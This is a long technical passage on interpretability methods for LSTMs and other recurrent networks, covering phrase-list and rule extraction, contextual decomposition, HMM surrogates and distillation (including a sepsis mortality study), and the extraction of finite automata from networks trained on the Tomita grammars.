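The list is not a good choice for classifying reviews. Murdoch and Szlam's table includes an older word-counting model, Naive Bayes, which reached 82.6% on the Treebank without using an LSTM. The list is useful only if it shows what the LSTM learned. That depends on its fidelity, and the accuracies give only a wide range for it. The best list could agree with the LSTM on anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2% of Yelp reviews and from 64.7% to 90.1% of Treebank sentences. Murdoch and Szlam say that the WikiMovies list approximates the LSTM with less than 6% error, but this is the difference in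 accuracy, and the two could give different answers to as many as 45.6% of the questions.

### Where one phrase misleads

Murdoch and Szlam give examples of Treebank sentences that the LSTM classified correctly but the list misclassified. One reviewer calls something "a great subject for a movie" but complains that Hollywood has squandered it. The list matched "is a great" and classified the review as positive. It made the same mistake with "witty dialogue", which the reviewer thought the film had mishandled, and with "gets the job done", from a reviewer who called the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". It made the opposite mistake with a reviewer who called a film a "big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", matching "mess" and classifying the review as negative.

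Part of the problem is that the first matching phrase on the list determines the classification. If a text contains "is a great", a phrase about squandering an opportunity has no effect if it is lower on the list, even if the text contains many other complaints. Adding up the scores of all the matching phrases would fix that.

The averaging is the other problem, and adding wouldn't fix it. The LSTM's factors for "is a great" are specific to each document, and they may be quite different in a review that is about to turn negative. The list replaces them with an average over every document that contains the phrase. It therefore loses whatever the LSTM does with the word "but", unless "but" and the words it affects fall within the same short phrase.

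### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, took on these interactions between words. Their method, contextual decomposition, starts from any phrase in a text and splits the LSTM's hidden state into two parts, one that comes from the phrase alone and one that involves anything else. The score for each class splits in the same way:

$$w_k\cdot h_T=w_k\cdot h_T^{\text{phrase}}+w_k\cdot h_T^{\text{rest}}$$

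The gates make this difficult, because they multiply values that come from different words. Murdoch and colleagues first rewrite each gate as a sum of contributions from the current word, the previous hidden state and the offset. A contribution is the change in the gate's value when that input joins the others, averaged over the possible orders of joining. For two inputs to a tanh, the contribution of $y_1$ is

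$$L(y_1)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Once the gates are written as sums, their products can be expanded into separate terms. Terms that come only from the phrase count towards the phrase's contribution, and terms that mix the phrase with other words count towards the remainder.

In the one-cell example, suppose the forget gate's offset alone would set the gate to 0.9, and word 2 lowers it by 0.65, to 0.25, ignoring any effect of the previous hidden state on the gates. Word 1's own contribution to the final cell value is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the interaction between the words is −0.65 × 0.8 = −0.52. The forget-gate method merges these into a single 0.2, so a strong word that a later word has cancelled looks the same as a weak word.

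Subtraction also gives the interaction. The two words together leave −0.3 in the cell, and subtracting 0.72 for word 1 and −0.5 for word 2 gives −0.52 again. Murdoch and colleagues studied negation in the Treebank this way. They took the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates. Phrases that negate something bad had clearly separate interactions from phrases that negate something good, which suggests that the LSTM had learned to reverse sentiment and was not just counting good and bad words.

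In the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, four earlier methods, including the forget-gate scores, rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

To test this more widely, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for reviews in which a passage making up between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the positive passages from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition got 0.74, plain gradients got 0.61 and the forget-gate scores got 0. The forget-gate scores tended to be higher for the negative passages, which makes them a poor guide to a passage's sentiment. They did better on single words. Their correlation with the weights of a simple linear model was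 0.56 on Yelp, slightly above contextual decomposition's 0.52, but on the Treebank it was 0.49, compared with 0.76 for contextual decomposition.

These tests rely on people's labels and on a second model, so they partly measure whether the scores look sensible. Poerner and colleagues tried to avoid human judgments of relevance. They joined fragments of different documents, had a network classify the result, and checked whether the word that each method rated most relevant came from a fragment of the predicted class. They also tested whether the methods could find the subject that determines a verb's form. They compared many methods, including the forget-gate scores, and recommended three others. One of the three, LIMSSE, is a small-scale form of distillation that runs the network on 3,000 short pieces of a text and fits a linear model to the outputs.

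*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that contextual decomposition can't compute a word's effect exactly, because words interact in nonlinear ways. The two parts add up to the LSTM's score, but dividing the score between them involves choices. The method recovers some of the interactions that the phrase list loses, but it doesn't produce a simpler model. It explains one prediction at a time and needs the LSTM to do so.

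### Rules built from internal variables

More recent work tries to extract short rules while preserving the model's interpretation of the words. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from large language models fine-tuned to classify text. None of the models was an LSTM, but the problem is much the same.

J-Miner translates the model's hidden states at each position into words from its vocabulary. A variable named "worse" is on if "worse" ranks near the top of this translation anywhere in the text, even if the text doesn't contain the word. The method picks the variables that best separate the classifier's own positive and negative answers, then fits either a short logical formula or a weighted sum to those answers. For a tweet calling the first *Twilight* film "soooo bad", the variable "amazing" turned on at "soooo", but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. A first-match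 list with "amazing" at the top would have misclassified the tweet.

Gao and colleagues measured how often simple rules agreed with the classifier on test cases from six yes-or-no tasks. A rule with one variable agreed on 76.7% of cases on average, and a weighted sum of 16 variables agreed on 88.8%, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam messages. Rules that could use only the literal words in the text did much worse. On sentiment, they agreed on 62.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for rules without that restriction. The word-only rules used at most 16 single words, so they are weaker than a long list of phrases, but the gap suggests that a model can draw much more from a text than the presence of particular words.

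High fidelity can come mostly from cases that both models get right, so Gao and colleagues looked at the 281 test cases that the classifier got wrong. The J-Miner rules repeated 66.2% of these mistakes and the literal-word rules 50.9%. Random guessing would repeat half. So the 16 variables explain some of the classifier's mistakes but leave about a third unexplained. Refitting the weights to the true labels lowered the J-Miner figure only slightly, to 63.7%, so most of what the rules capture about the mistakes comes from the choice of variables.

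The variables are also harder to check than phrases, because a reader can look for "hidden gem" in a review but has to inspect the model's hidden states to tell whether "worse" is on. Gao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the variables from the text, so that the rule could run without the classifier. The rule's agreement with the classifier rose to 91.1%, although the small network got all 16 variables right in only 18.4% of cases. When they also trained the network on the classifier's soft labels, agreement rose to 93.3%, but the share of cases with all 16 variables right fell to 17.1%.

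## Can a few hidden states stand in for the LSTM's memory?

A ranked list of phrases has no memory, so it can't copy how an LSTM carries information from one part of a sequence to another. A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a very small memory. At every step it is in one of a few states, and each state makes some observations more likely than others. If five or twenty such states could replace an LSTM's memory, a person could study each one and then follow a sequence as it moved between them.

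An HMM is in exactly one of its states at a time, whereas the LSTM's hidden state is a vector of numbers. The HMM's states are called hidden because an observer sees only what they produce.

Suppose a slot machine is always either generous or mean. A generous machine pays out on 70% of pulls and a mean one on 30%, and after each pull the machine switches with probability 0.1. The player sees only wins and losses. At the start, both states are equally likely. After one win, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.70 that the machine was generous. It may have switched since, so the probability that it is generous for the next pull is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A second win raises this to 0.82, and a loss would lower it to 0.45. For any number of states, the update is

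$$p_{t+1}(j)\;\propto\;P(x_{t+1}\mid j)\sum_i p_t(i)\,T_{ij}$$

Here $p_t(i)$ is the probability of state $i$ after $t$ observations, $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $P(x\mid j)$ is the probability that state $j$ produces observation $x$. Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 1.

The model retains only one number about past pulls, the probability that the machine is generous. An HMM with $K$ states retains $K-1$ such numbers.

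The usual score for such models is the predictive log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. In the example, the model gave the first win a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.564, so the score is −0.63. Scores closer to zero are better.

### An HMM fitted to the LSTM's hidden states

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained a two-layer LSTM to read text one character at a time, then fitted a 20-state HMM to its hidden state vectors. Each HMM state represents a cluster of similar vectors with its own centre and spread. They chose 20 states because almost all the variation in the LSTM's vectors lay along 20 directions.

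For comparison, they also trained HMMs directly on the text, as well as small single-layer LSTMs. The scores on held-out text were:

| Model | Shakespeare | Linux code | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM fitted to LSTM hidden states, 20 states | −2.74 | not reported | −2.58 |
| HMM trained on the text, 10 states | −2.69 | −2.76 | −2.43 |
| HMM trained on the text, 20 states | −2.50 | −2.55 | −2.28 |
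| LSTM with 5 units | −2.41 | −2.54 | −2.22 |

The HMM fitted to the LSTM did worse than an HMM with half as many states trained on the text. On Shakespeare, its score corresponds to a typical probability of 6.5% for the correct next character, compared with 8.2% for the 20-state HMM trained on the text. An LSTM with 20 units scored −2.03, which corresponds to about 13%.

The paper doesn't discuss why, but the training goal is a likely reason. An HMM fitted to hidden states is trained to describe the vectors, so a direction in which they vary a lot will shape its states even if that direction hardly affects the next character. Converting HMM states back to characters may lose more information. The paper doesn't explain this step, but the model has 1,300 parameters, or 65 per state, which suggests one fixed list of character probabilities for each state. If so, all the vectors assigned to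 a state lead to the same prediction, whereas the LSTM's own prediction depends on the exact vector.

An LSTM's hidden state is only part of its memory. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, point out that the next hidden state depends on the cell state as well as the last hidden state and the new input. Two moments with identical hidden states can therefore lead to different next states even with the same input, and an HMM fitted to the hidden states alone can't tell those moments apart.

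These scores compare each model with the text, so they also don't measure fidelity to the two-layer LSTM that supplied the hidden states. The table has no score for that LSTM.

### Giving the HMM part of the work

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez had more success with hybrids. They first trained an HMM on the text, then fed its state probabilities into the layer that predicts the next character, alongside the hidden state of a small LSTM. The LSTM only had to learn what the HMM missed. The HMM's states are part of the hybrid's calculation, so explaining them explains part of how the model works, even though the HMM is not a copy of another model.

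The HMM helped most when the LSTM was small. On the Linux code, an LSTM with 5 units scored −2.54 alone, −2.33 with a 10-state HMM and −2.25 with a 20-state HMM. With 20 units, the corresponding scores were −1.88, −1.87 and −1.85. A larger LSTM can learn on its own most of what the HMM adds, and then the HMM, which is the readable part of the hybrid, explains little of the hybrid's performance.

Colouring the text by state showed that the HMM and LSTM parts picked up partly different features. On Shakespeare, one HMM state marked spaces, another marked punctuation and the ends of words, and a third marked some vowels. The LSTM part also marked spaces, but it marked only some of the punctuation and did not pick out vowels.

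In a later version of the paper, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez left out the HMM fitted to hidden states and added a test in which the models predicted heartbeats from six signals, including an electrocardiogram. On a long recording from one patient, a 10-state HMM scored −0.34 and the best LSTM −0.33. The LSTM reached that score only after the researchers had converted the signals to discrete levels, and it scored −0.63 on the original signals. With several patients, all the models scored −0.54 on the original signals. So a 10-state HMM could predict heartbeats about as well as an LSTM, but on text even a 20-state HMM did much worse than an LSTM with 20 units.

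### Teaching an HMM which patients are alike

An HMM can also learn from an LSTM without modelling the LSTM's hidden states directly. In *Knowledge Distillation via Constrained Variational Inference* (2022), Saeedi, Utsumi and colleagues fitted the HMM to patients' measurements and used the LSTM only to indicate which patients the HMM should treat as similar. In *A Knowledge Distillation Approach for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2023), Anna Wong and colleagues applied this method to 7,663 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 13% of the patients died in hospital. The teacher was an LSTM that predicted these deaths from the first 24 hours of intensive care, and the student was an autoregressive HMM with five states.

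In an ordinary HMM, each state has its own typical observations. In an autoregressive HMM, each state has its own rule for how the next observation follows from the last:

$$z_t\sim\pi_{z_{t-1}},\qquad x_t=A_{z_t}x_{t-1}+b_{z_t}+e_t,\qquad e_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_{z_t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the patient's state in hour $t$, and $\pi_{z_{t-1}}$ gives the probabilities of moving from the previous state to each possible state. The vector $x_t$ holds that hour's 34 measurements. The matrix $A$, the offset $b$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the random noise $e_t$ all depend on the state.

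With a single measurement, such as blood lactate, and no noise, a state with the rule $x_t=0.9x_{t-1}+0.1$ moves a patient from 2.0 to 1.9, while one with the rule $x_t=0.9x_{t-1}+0.4$ moves the same patient to 2.2. Over many hours, the level approaches 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second. The states therefore describe where a patient is heading as well as the current reading, which is useful in intensive care. But with 34 measurements, the matrix $A$ has 1,156 entries for each state, so even a five-state model isn't easy to read in full.

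Because the LSTM's hidden state and the student's five states differ in form, the method matches similarities between patients, an idea that Saeedi and colleagues took from Frederick Tung and Greg Mori. Let $F^t$ be a table with one row for each of $N$ patients, containing the LSTM's features for that patient. Saeedi and colleagues used the hidden state after the last hour. The student's table $F^s$ contains the average probability of each state over the patient's stay. Multiplying each table by its own transpose gives a similarity score for every pair of patients:

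$$\tilde F^t=F^tF^{t\top},\qquad \tilde F^s=F^sF^{s\top}$$

The method then scales every row to length 1, giving $\bar F^t$ and $\bar F^s$, and minimises

$$-\text{ELBO}+\frac{\gamma}{N^2}\,\lVert\bar F^s-\bar F^t\rVert^2$$

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is never greater than the log-probability of the patients' measurements under the student. Raising it generally makes the student describe the measurements better. The second term is the squared difference between the two similarity tables, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term.

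For example, suppose the LSTM's features for three patients are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first patient's similarities to all three, including itself, are 1, 0.8 and 0, which become 0.78, 0.62 and 0 after scaling. Suppose the student puts the first patient always in state 1, the third always in state 2, and the second in each state half the time. The first patient's similarities in the student are then 1, 0.5 and 0, which become 0.89, 0.45 and 0 after scaling. The loss falls if the student assigns more of the second patient's hours to state 1, which makes that patient more similar to the first.

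Two things limit how closely the tables can match. Probabilities are never negative, so the student can't give two patients a negative similarity, though an LSTM can. A table built from five states can also hold at most five independent patterns of similarity, even if the LSTM's table has more.

### How well the sepsis student predicts

The states alone don't give a prediction. A separate logistic regression, trained on the true outcomes, turns each patient's state probabilities into a risk. Wong and colleagues also used the states from the mortality model to predict four other outcomes over the following 48 hours, again with a logistic regression for each. For comparison, they trained a new LSTM for every outcome. The AUROCs on the test patients were:

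| Outcome | LSTM | HMM taught by the mortality LSTM | HMM with a supervised constraint | HMM without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.633 | 0.540 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.663 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.481 |
| Dialysis | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.563 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.601 | 0.638 | 0.489 | 0.453 |
| Diuretics | 0.640 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.488 |

In predicting death in hospital, the student kept 89% of the LSTM's advantage over guessing, compared with 12% for the HMM without a teacher. The supervised constraint, which trained the HMM's states to predict the true outcome directly, worked much less well than the LSTM's guidance. The number of states seems to matter little, since students with 10, 15 and 20 states did about as well as the one with five.

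The student matched the LSTM at predicting dialysis and beat it at predicting ventilation, even though its states came from a teacher trained only to predict death. But if these outcomes were as common among the test patients as in the whole group, only about 23 test patients needed dialysis and about 32 needed ventilation. Differences of 0.002 and 0.037 mean little with so few cases.

Saeedi and colleagues' earlier test gave a weaker result but included confidence intervals. It used 11,648 sepsis patients from an older database, with 29 measurements and at least 48 hours of data each. The LSTM had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.74), the student 0.65 (0.61 to 0.68) and the HMM without a teacher 0.56 (0.52 to 0.59). This is good evidence that the teacher helped, though the student's advantage over guessing was only about 71% of the LSTM's. A later thesis, *Switching State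 Space Modeling via Constrained Inference for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Su, 2025), applied the same general approach to two clinical datasets and reported predictions comparable to those of leading deep learning models.

However, the HMM without a teacher may be too weak a baseline. In the 2023 study, its inputs included the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, so its near-chance result suggests that its five states missed much of the information about risk in those inputs. A logistic regression directly on the 34 measurements would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

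### A low-risk state and a high-risk state

Wong and colleagues then looked for states that went with death. For each test patient, they found the most likely sequence of states and calculated the share of time in each state. They related these shares to death one state at a time:

| State | Odds ratio for death, per percentage point of time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.932 to 0.961 |
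| 2 | 1.087 | 1.014 to 1.164 |
| 3 | 1.057 | 1.039 to 1.075 |

They call state 1 low-risk and state 3 high-risk. Each extra hour in state 3 (about 4.2% of the day) is associated with 26% higher odds of death, and each extra hour in state 1 with 20% lower odds. When they analysed the states together, states 1 and 3 remained significantly associated with death, but state 2 did not. The association between state 3 and dialysis disappeared in the joint analysis.

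The paper also charts the course of two patients. One spent a few hours in state 3, returned to state 1 around when the staff reduced drugs that raise blood pressure, and survived. The other started in state 1, was in state 3 by the end of the day as the dose of these drugs and the SOFA score rose, and died. A clinician can follow such a chart much more easily than 24 hidden-state vectors. But the drug dose and the SOFA score are both inputs to the student, so state 3 may partly reflect that the staff were already treating a very sick patient.

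The label "high-risk" is based on patient outcomes and doesn't explain what state 3 means medically. That would require interpreting the state's own rule, given by $A$ and $b$ in the equation, which Wong and colleagues don't do.

### Does the student match the LSTM's decisions?

As evidence that the distillation worked, Wong and colleagues show the two similarity tables for the test patients as coloured grids, which look alike. They don't report how often the student and the LSTM agree about a patient.

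Matching similarities doesn't guarantee such agreement. If the LSTM's output layer gives one unit a weight of 10, two patients who differ by only 0.17 on that unit can have predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.70. Their hidden states are almost the same, so the method trains the student to treat them alike. It also trains the student to reproduce similarities that come from units the output layer doesn't use. The final logistic regression learns from the true outcomes, so it doesn't correct the student towards the LSTM's decisions. The LSTM also had 13 inputs that the student lacked, including whether a patient was already on dialysis or a ventilator.

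The step from the measurements to the states is also opaque. A second neural network, the recognition network, estimates the state probabilities from a patient's record, because calculating them exactly is often too hard in models of this kind. The similarity term trains this network too. A reader can understand the five rules and the logistic regression and still not know why the recognition network assigned a certain hour to state 3.

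The rules themselves may also have become less accurate. The total log-likelihood of the measurements was −1.73 million for the HMM without a teacher and −2.73 million for the student. Wong and colleagues call these comparable. If the totals cover all 7,663 patients, the difference is about 5.4 per patient-hour, so the student gives a typical hour's measurements a probability density about 230 times lower. Spread over 34 measurements, that is a modest factor of about 1.17 each. If the totals cover only the test patients, the factor is about 2.9 per measurement, and "comparable" is hard to defend. The supervised version did far worse, at −43.1 million.

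Wong was more cautious in a thesis from the same year, *Knowledge Distillation for Interpretable Clinical Time Series Outcome Prediction*, and saw "room for improvement" in how well the student models the measurements. Wong also tried another way of fitting the student, expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the states and refitting their rules.

In Saeedi and colleagues' sepsis test, adding the teacher improved the fit, raising the ELBO from −5.5 million to −0.4 million. But the teacher is an extra constraint, which can't raise the best ELBO a model could reach, so the HMM without a teacher must have settled on a poor solution. Some of the student's advantage in that test may therefore come from better training rather than from anything the LSTM had learned about sepsis.

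### States with names

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *MEME*, stayed closer to the LSTM and measured fidelity. They grouped its hidden states into clusters and named each cluster after the class that made up more than 80% of it, or "uncertain" if no class did. Automaton extraction often begins with similar clusters but takes symbols as input, whereas MEME takes continuous measurements. For each cluster, MEME trains a classifier to predict the LSTM's next cluster from the new measurements. The cluster at the last step determines MEME's answer.

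They tried it on predicting whether a room was occupied, using temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide, and on predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used two clusters for room occupancy and three for the patients ("healthy", "sick" and "uncertain"). The classifiers were either small decision trees or neural networks.

| | Room occupancy | Death in hospital |
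|---|---|---|
| LSTM, accuracy | 96.1% | 85.5% |
| Copy with trees, accuracy | 95.8% | 79.7% |
| Copy with trees, fidelity | 95.9% | 87.5% |
| Copy with neural networks, accuracy | 96.0% | 82.3% |
| Copy with neural networks, fidelity | 97.1% | 91.7% |

Two states and some shallow trees were nearly enough to match the LSTM on the room data, where the main clue was whether the light was on. On the patient data, the readable copy disagreed with the LSTM on one case in eight and missed 19% of the deaths the LSTM predicted. This test was also easy, because Kazhdan and colleagues balanced the two outcomes and kept only cases with an LSTM output of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. The copy's fidelity on borderline patients is therefore unknown.

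The copy shows that, in the data, the LSTM's prediction always passed through "uncertain" on its way from "healthy" to "sick". The cluster names add little to this, because "sick" just means that most of the cluster's members belong to the class that died. The clusters also hide any movement inside them, so a patient's hidden state can drift towards the edge of "healthy" for ten hours without changing the copy's state. Kazhdan and colleagues partly made up for this by letting the classifiers use several earlier measurements, but then the clusters are no longer the copy's only memory.

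### Very small recurrent networks

A student can also keep continuous values but have very few of them. Ji-An and colleagues trained recurrent networks, often with only one to four units, to predict the choices of animals and people in games with changing rewards. The networks used gated recurrent units, whose hidden state is the network's entire memory.

Ji-An and colleagues used distillation because small networks need a lot of data. They trained a large teacher on the choices of many subjects, with a label for each subject, and then trained a tiny student on one subject's data to match the teacher's choice probabilities. For one mouse, the student needed only 350 trials to beat the best conventional model of learning, while a tiny network trained without a teacher needed 3,000. They judged each student by how well it predicted the subject's choices, because they wanted to explain the subject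 rather than the teacher.

A one-unit network is simple enough that Ji-An and colleagues could plot how much its preference between two options changed after each outcome, depending on how strong the preference was before. In one task, monkeys chose between an option that paid out on 70% of trials and one that paid out on 30%, and the rates sometimes swapped, much like the slot machine above. A two-state HMM treats a loss on one option as evidence that the other is better, but in the network fitted to one monkey, preference drifted towards indifference after losses.

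They also tested what they read from the drawings. In a network with two units, the value of an option that had just failed to give a reward drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. When they added this rule to a conventional learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with a drift to zero, and almost as well as the network. The sepsis studies contain no comparable test of their five states.

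Ji-An and colleagues made the same plots for a recurrent network they had trained to maximize reward in a related task. Its preferences changed much as they would in a two-state HMM, so two states accounted for most of what its memory did. Unlike in the HMM, though, the current preference and the latest outcome did not fully determine the network's next preference, which also depended slightly on what had happened earlier.

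## How is a finite automaton extracted from an LSTM?

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string symbol by symbol, and each symbol takes it along a fixed transition to the next state. The state it reaches at the end determines whether it accepts or rejects the string. Its current state is always known, whereas an observer can only estimate the state of a hidden Markov model, which moves between states at random. If a small DFA gave the same answers as an LSTM, a person could draw it on one page and work out how the LSTM would classify any string.

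A DFA has five parts: an alphabet $\Sigma$ of symbols, a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a set of accepting states $F$, and a function $\delta$ that gives the next state for every state and symbol. A DFA that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is the accepting state. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. On the string 1011, it moves from "even" to "odd", "odd", "even" and finally "odd", so it rejects the string.

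A DFA suits an LSTM that accepts or rejects each string, but an LSTM that outputs probabilities usually needs an automaton with numbers on its transitions.

### Seven small test languages

In this field, a language is simply a set of strings, and a regular language is one that some DFA accepts exactly. Most research on extracting automata uses seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982, known as the Tomita grammars:

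| Grammar | Accepted strings | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No "000" anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | A run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 |

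The counts include dead ends. In grammar 1, for example, a single 0 sends the DFA to a rejecting state that it never leaves.

Researchers know the correct DFA for each of these languages, so they can check an extracted automaton against it. This check isn't possible for film reviews or patient records, which may have no correct automaton.

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that the seven languages differ a lot in difficulty. Grammar 1 accepts only one of the 16,384 strings with 14 symbols. Grammar 5 accepts half of them, and changing any single symbol changes the answer, so a network has to take every symbol into account.

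### Grouping the state vectors

The oldest way to extract a DFA starts from the network's state vectors. In the late 1980s, researchers found that when a simple RNN learned a regular language, its vectors formed clusters that behaved much like the states of a DFA. C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others built on this in the 1990s. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its state vector after every symbol.
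2. Divide the vectors into groups, each of which becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each group and symbol, record which group the network moves to next. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts most of the strings that end there.
4. Minimise the automaton by merging states that give the same answers whatever symbols follow.

Suppose a network recognises strings with an even number of 1s, and its state is a single number. The state is 0.05 for the empty string, 0.10 after "0", 0.30 after "11", 0.90 after "1" and 0.95 after "10". Dividing these values into three groups puts 0.05 and 0.10 together, 0.90 and 0.95 together, and 0.30 on its own. The network accepts strings in both of the lower groups. If a 1 leads from both to the high group, and a 0 leads from both to the lowest group, the two lower groups behave identically. Minimisation merges them, leaving the correct two-state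 automaton.

Omlin and Giles formed the groups by dividing each vector entry's range into equal intervals. With two intervals per entry, a vector of 8 entries has 256 possible groups, but one of 50 entries has about 10^15. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) tried this on LSTMs of size 500 that had learned languages with ten-state DFAs. After 500 seconds, the extracted automata averaged about 65,000 states but could not process any of the 50-symbol test strings because they lacked the necessary transitions.

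Clustering with k-means avoids this explosion by dividing the recorded vectors into a chosen number of groups, $k$. However, vectors in the same group can move to different groups on the same symbol. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the transitions that occurred more often.

One study compared how well k-means extraction works on five kinds of recurrent network with roughly equal numbers of parameters. For each kind of network and each Tomita grammar, the researchers trained from ten random starting points and tried every $k$ from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per combination. Extraction generally got worse as the grammars got harder. On the hardest ones, second-order networks and a closely related kind yielded the correct DFA much more often than the others, including the LSTM.

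A second-order network has a separate weight matrix for each input symbol, so each symbol transforms the state in its own way, much as each symbol has its own transitions in a DFA. An LSTM instead adds the effects of the symbol and the previous state inside each gate. Wang and colleagues compared the extracted automata with the true languages, so a mismatch could mean either that the LSTM had learned the language badly or that k-means had divided its states badly.

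Other researchers have adapted clustering to LSTMs. In 2020, Bo-Jian Hou and Zhi-Hua Zhou clustered the hidden states of several gated networks and favoured simple designs with a single gate. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, trained LSTMs to predict the next symbol in the Reber grammar, an artificial grammar that psychologists use to study how people learn rules unconsciously. They built automata from valid sequences alone, because real datasets often contain no invalid ones. They also tried the method on electrical diagrams, whose underlying grammar was unknown.

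In 2022, William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis extracted automata without choosing the number of groups in advance. They built a tree with a separate state for each prefix of the strings in a sample, then merged states whose hidden vectors were similar enough. The method recovered accurate automata for all seven Tomita grammars. It worked better when training continued after the network reached perfect accuracy.

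### Does the network really have these states?

In 1994, John Kolen objected that the states found this way may come from how the researcher divides the space rather than from the network.

Suppose a network's state is one number between 0 and 1, and each symbol moves it halfway towards 0 or halfway towards 1. If we cut the range at 0.5, the automaton has two states, which record the last symbol. For the same network, cutting the range into quarters gives four states, which record the last two symbols, and cutting it into eighths gives eight. If the network accepts whenever the number is above 0.5, minimisation reduces all three automata to the same two-state automaton. But if the network outputs the number itself, finer cuts keep adding states.

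Mike Casey answered part of this objection in 1996. He considered networks that recognise a regular language robustly, meaning they still give the right answers if a little noise disturbs the state at every step. The state space of such a network must contain separate regions that correspond to the states of the smallest DFA, so a fine enough division of the space will distinguish them. It is hard to tell whether a trained LSTM meets this condition, because even one with a perfect score on a test set could fail on longer strings or under noise.

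More recent work shows how states like these can form during training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units and no gates to report whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. The training data contained every string of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by assigning two strings to the same state only if they led to the same hidden vector.

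The automaton first grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. The network had in effect memorised the data. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained. At that point the network also became accurate on much longer strings, including some of 10,000 symbols.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging as a side effect of reducing the error. Suppose two strings have nearby vectors and the same correct answer, but the network gets only one of them right. Moving the wrong vector towards the right one improves its answer. Their simplified theory predicts that two strings merge if the correct answers are the same after every continuation in the training data, and if

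$$C<N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings. $G$ is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between vectors, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Since $G$ is less than 1, a larger $m$ raises the right-hand side for a given $N$, so longer strings merge more easily, while some short strings may keep separate states that the task doesn't need.

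In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in every pair had the same correct answers after every continuation. The merging came from training rather than from a grid the researchers chose, which is some reassurance against Kolen's objection. The theory assumes no particular architecture, but the evidence comes from a simple task and a network without an LSTM's gates and cell state.

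### Learning the automaton from the LSTM's answers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead built the DFA mainly from the network's answers, using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on two kinds of query. A membership query is a question about whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence query is a question about whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly the strings in the language. If it doesn't, the reply must include a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

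Membership queries are easy to answer, because the program only has to run the string through the LSTM. Suppose the LSTM accepts strings with an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string and then adds one symbol at a time:

| String | LSTM's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Becomes state A |
| 0 | Accept | Matches A, so a 0 leads from A back to A |
| 1 | Reject | Matches no state, so becomes state B |
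| 10 | Reject | Matches B, so a 0 leads from B back to B |
| 11 | Accept | Matches A, so a 1 leads from B to A |

Every transition now leads to an existing state. The table is then "closed", and L* proposes the two-state DFA.

Two strings that the LSTM classifies the same way may still need different states. For example, an LSTM that has learned Tomita grammar 4, which forbids "000", accepts the empty string, "0" and "1", so L* first proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. The counterexample "000" leads L* to compare how the LSTM classifies strings after the same ending is added to each. Adding "00" to the empty string gives "00", which the LSTM accepts, but adding "00" to "0" gives "000", which it rejects, so the empty string and "0" need different states. In the finished DFA, two strings share a state only if no ending would separate them, so the states contain exactly what the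 DFA has to remember about the string so far.

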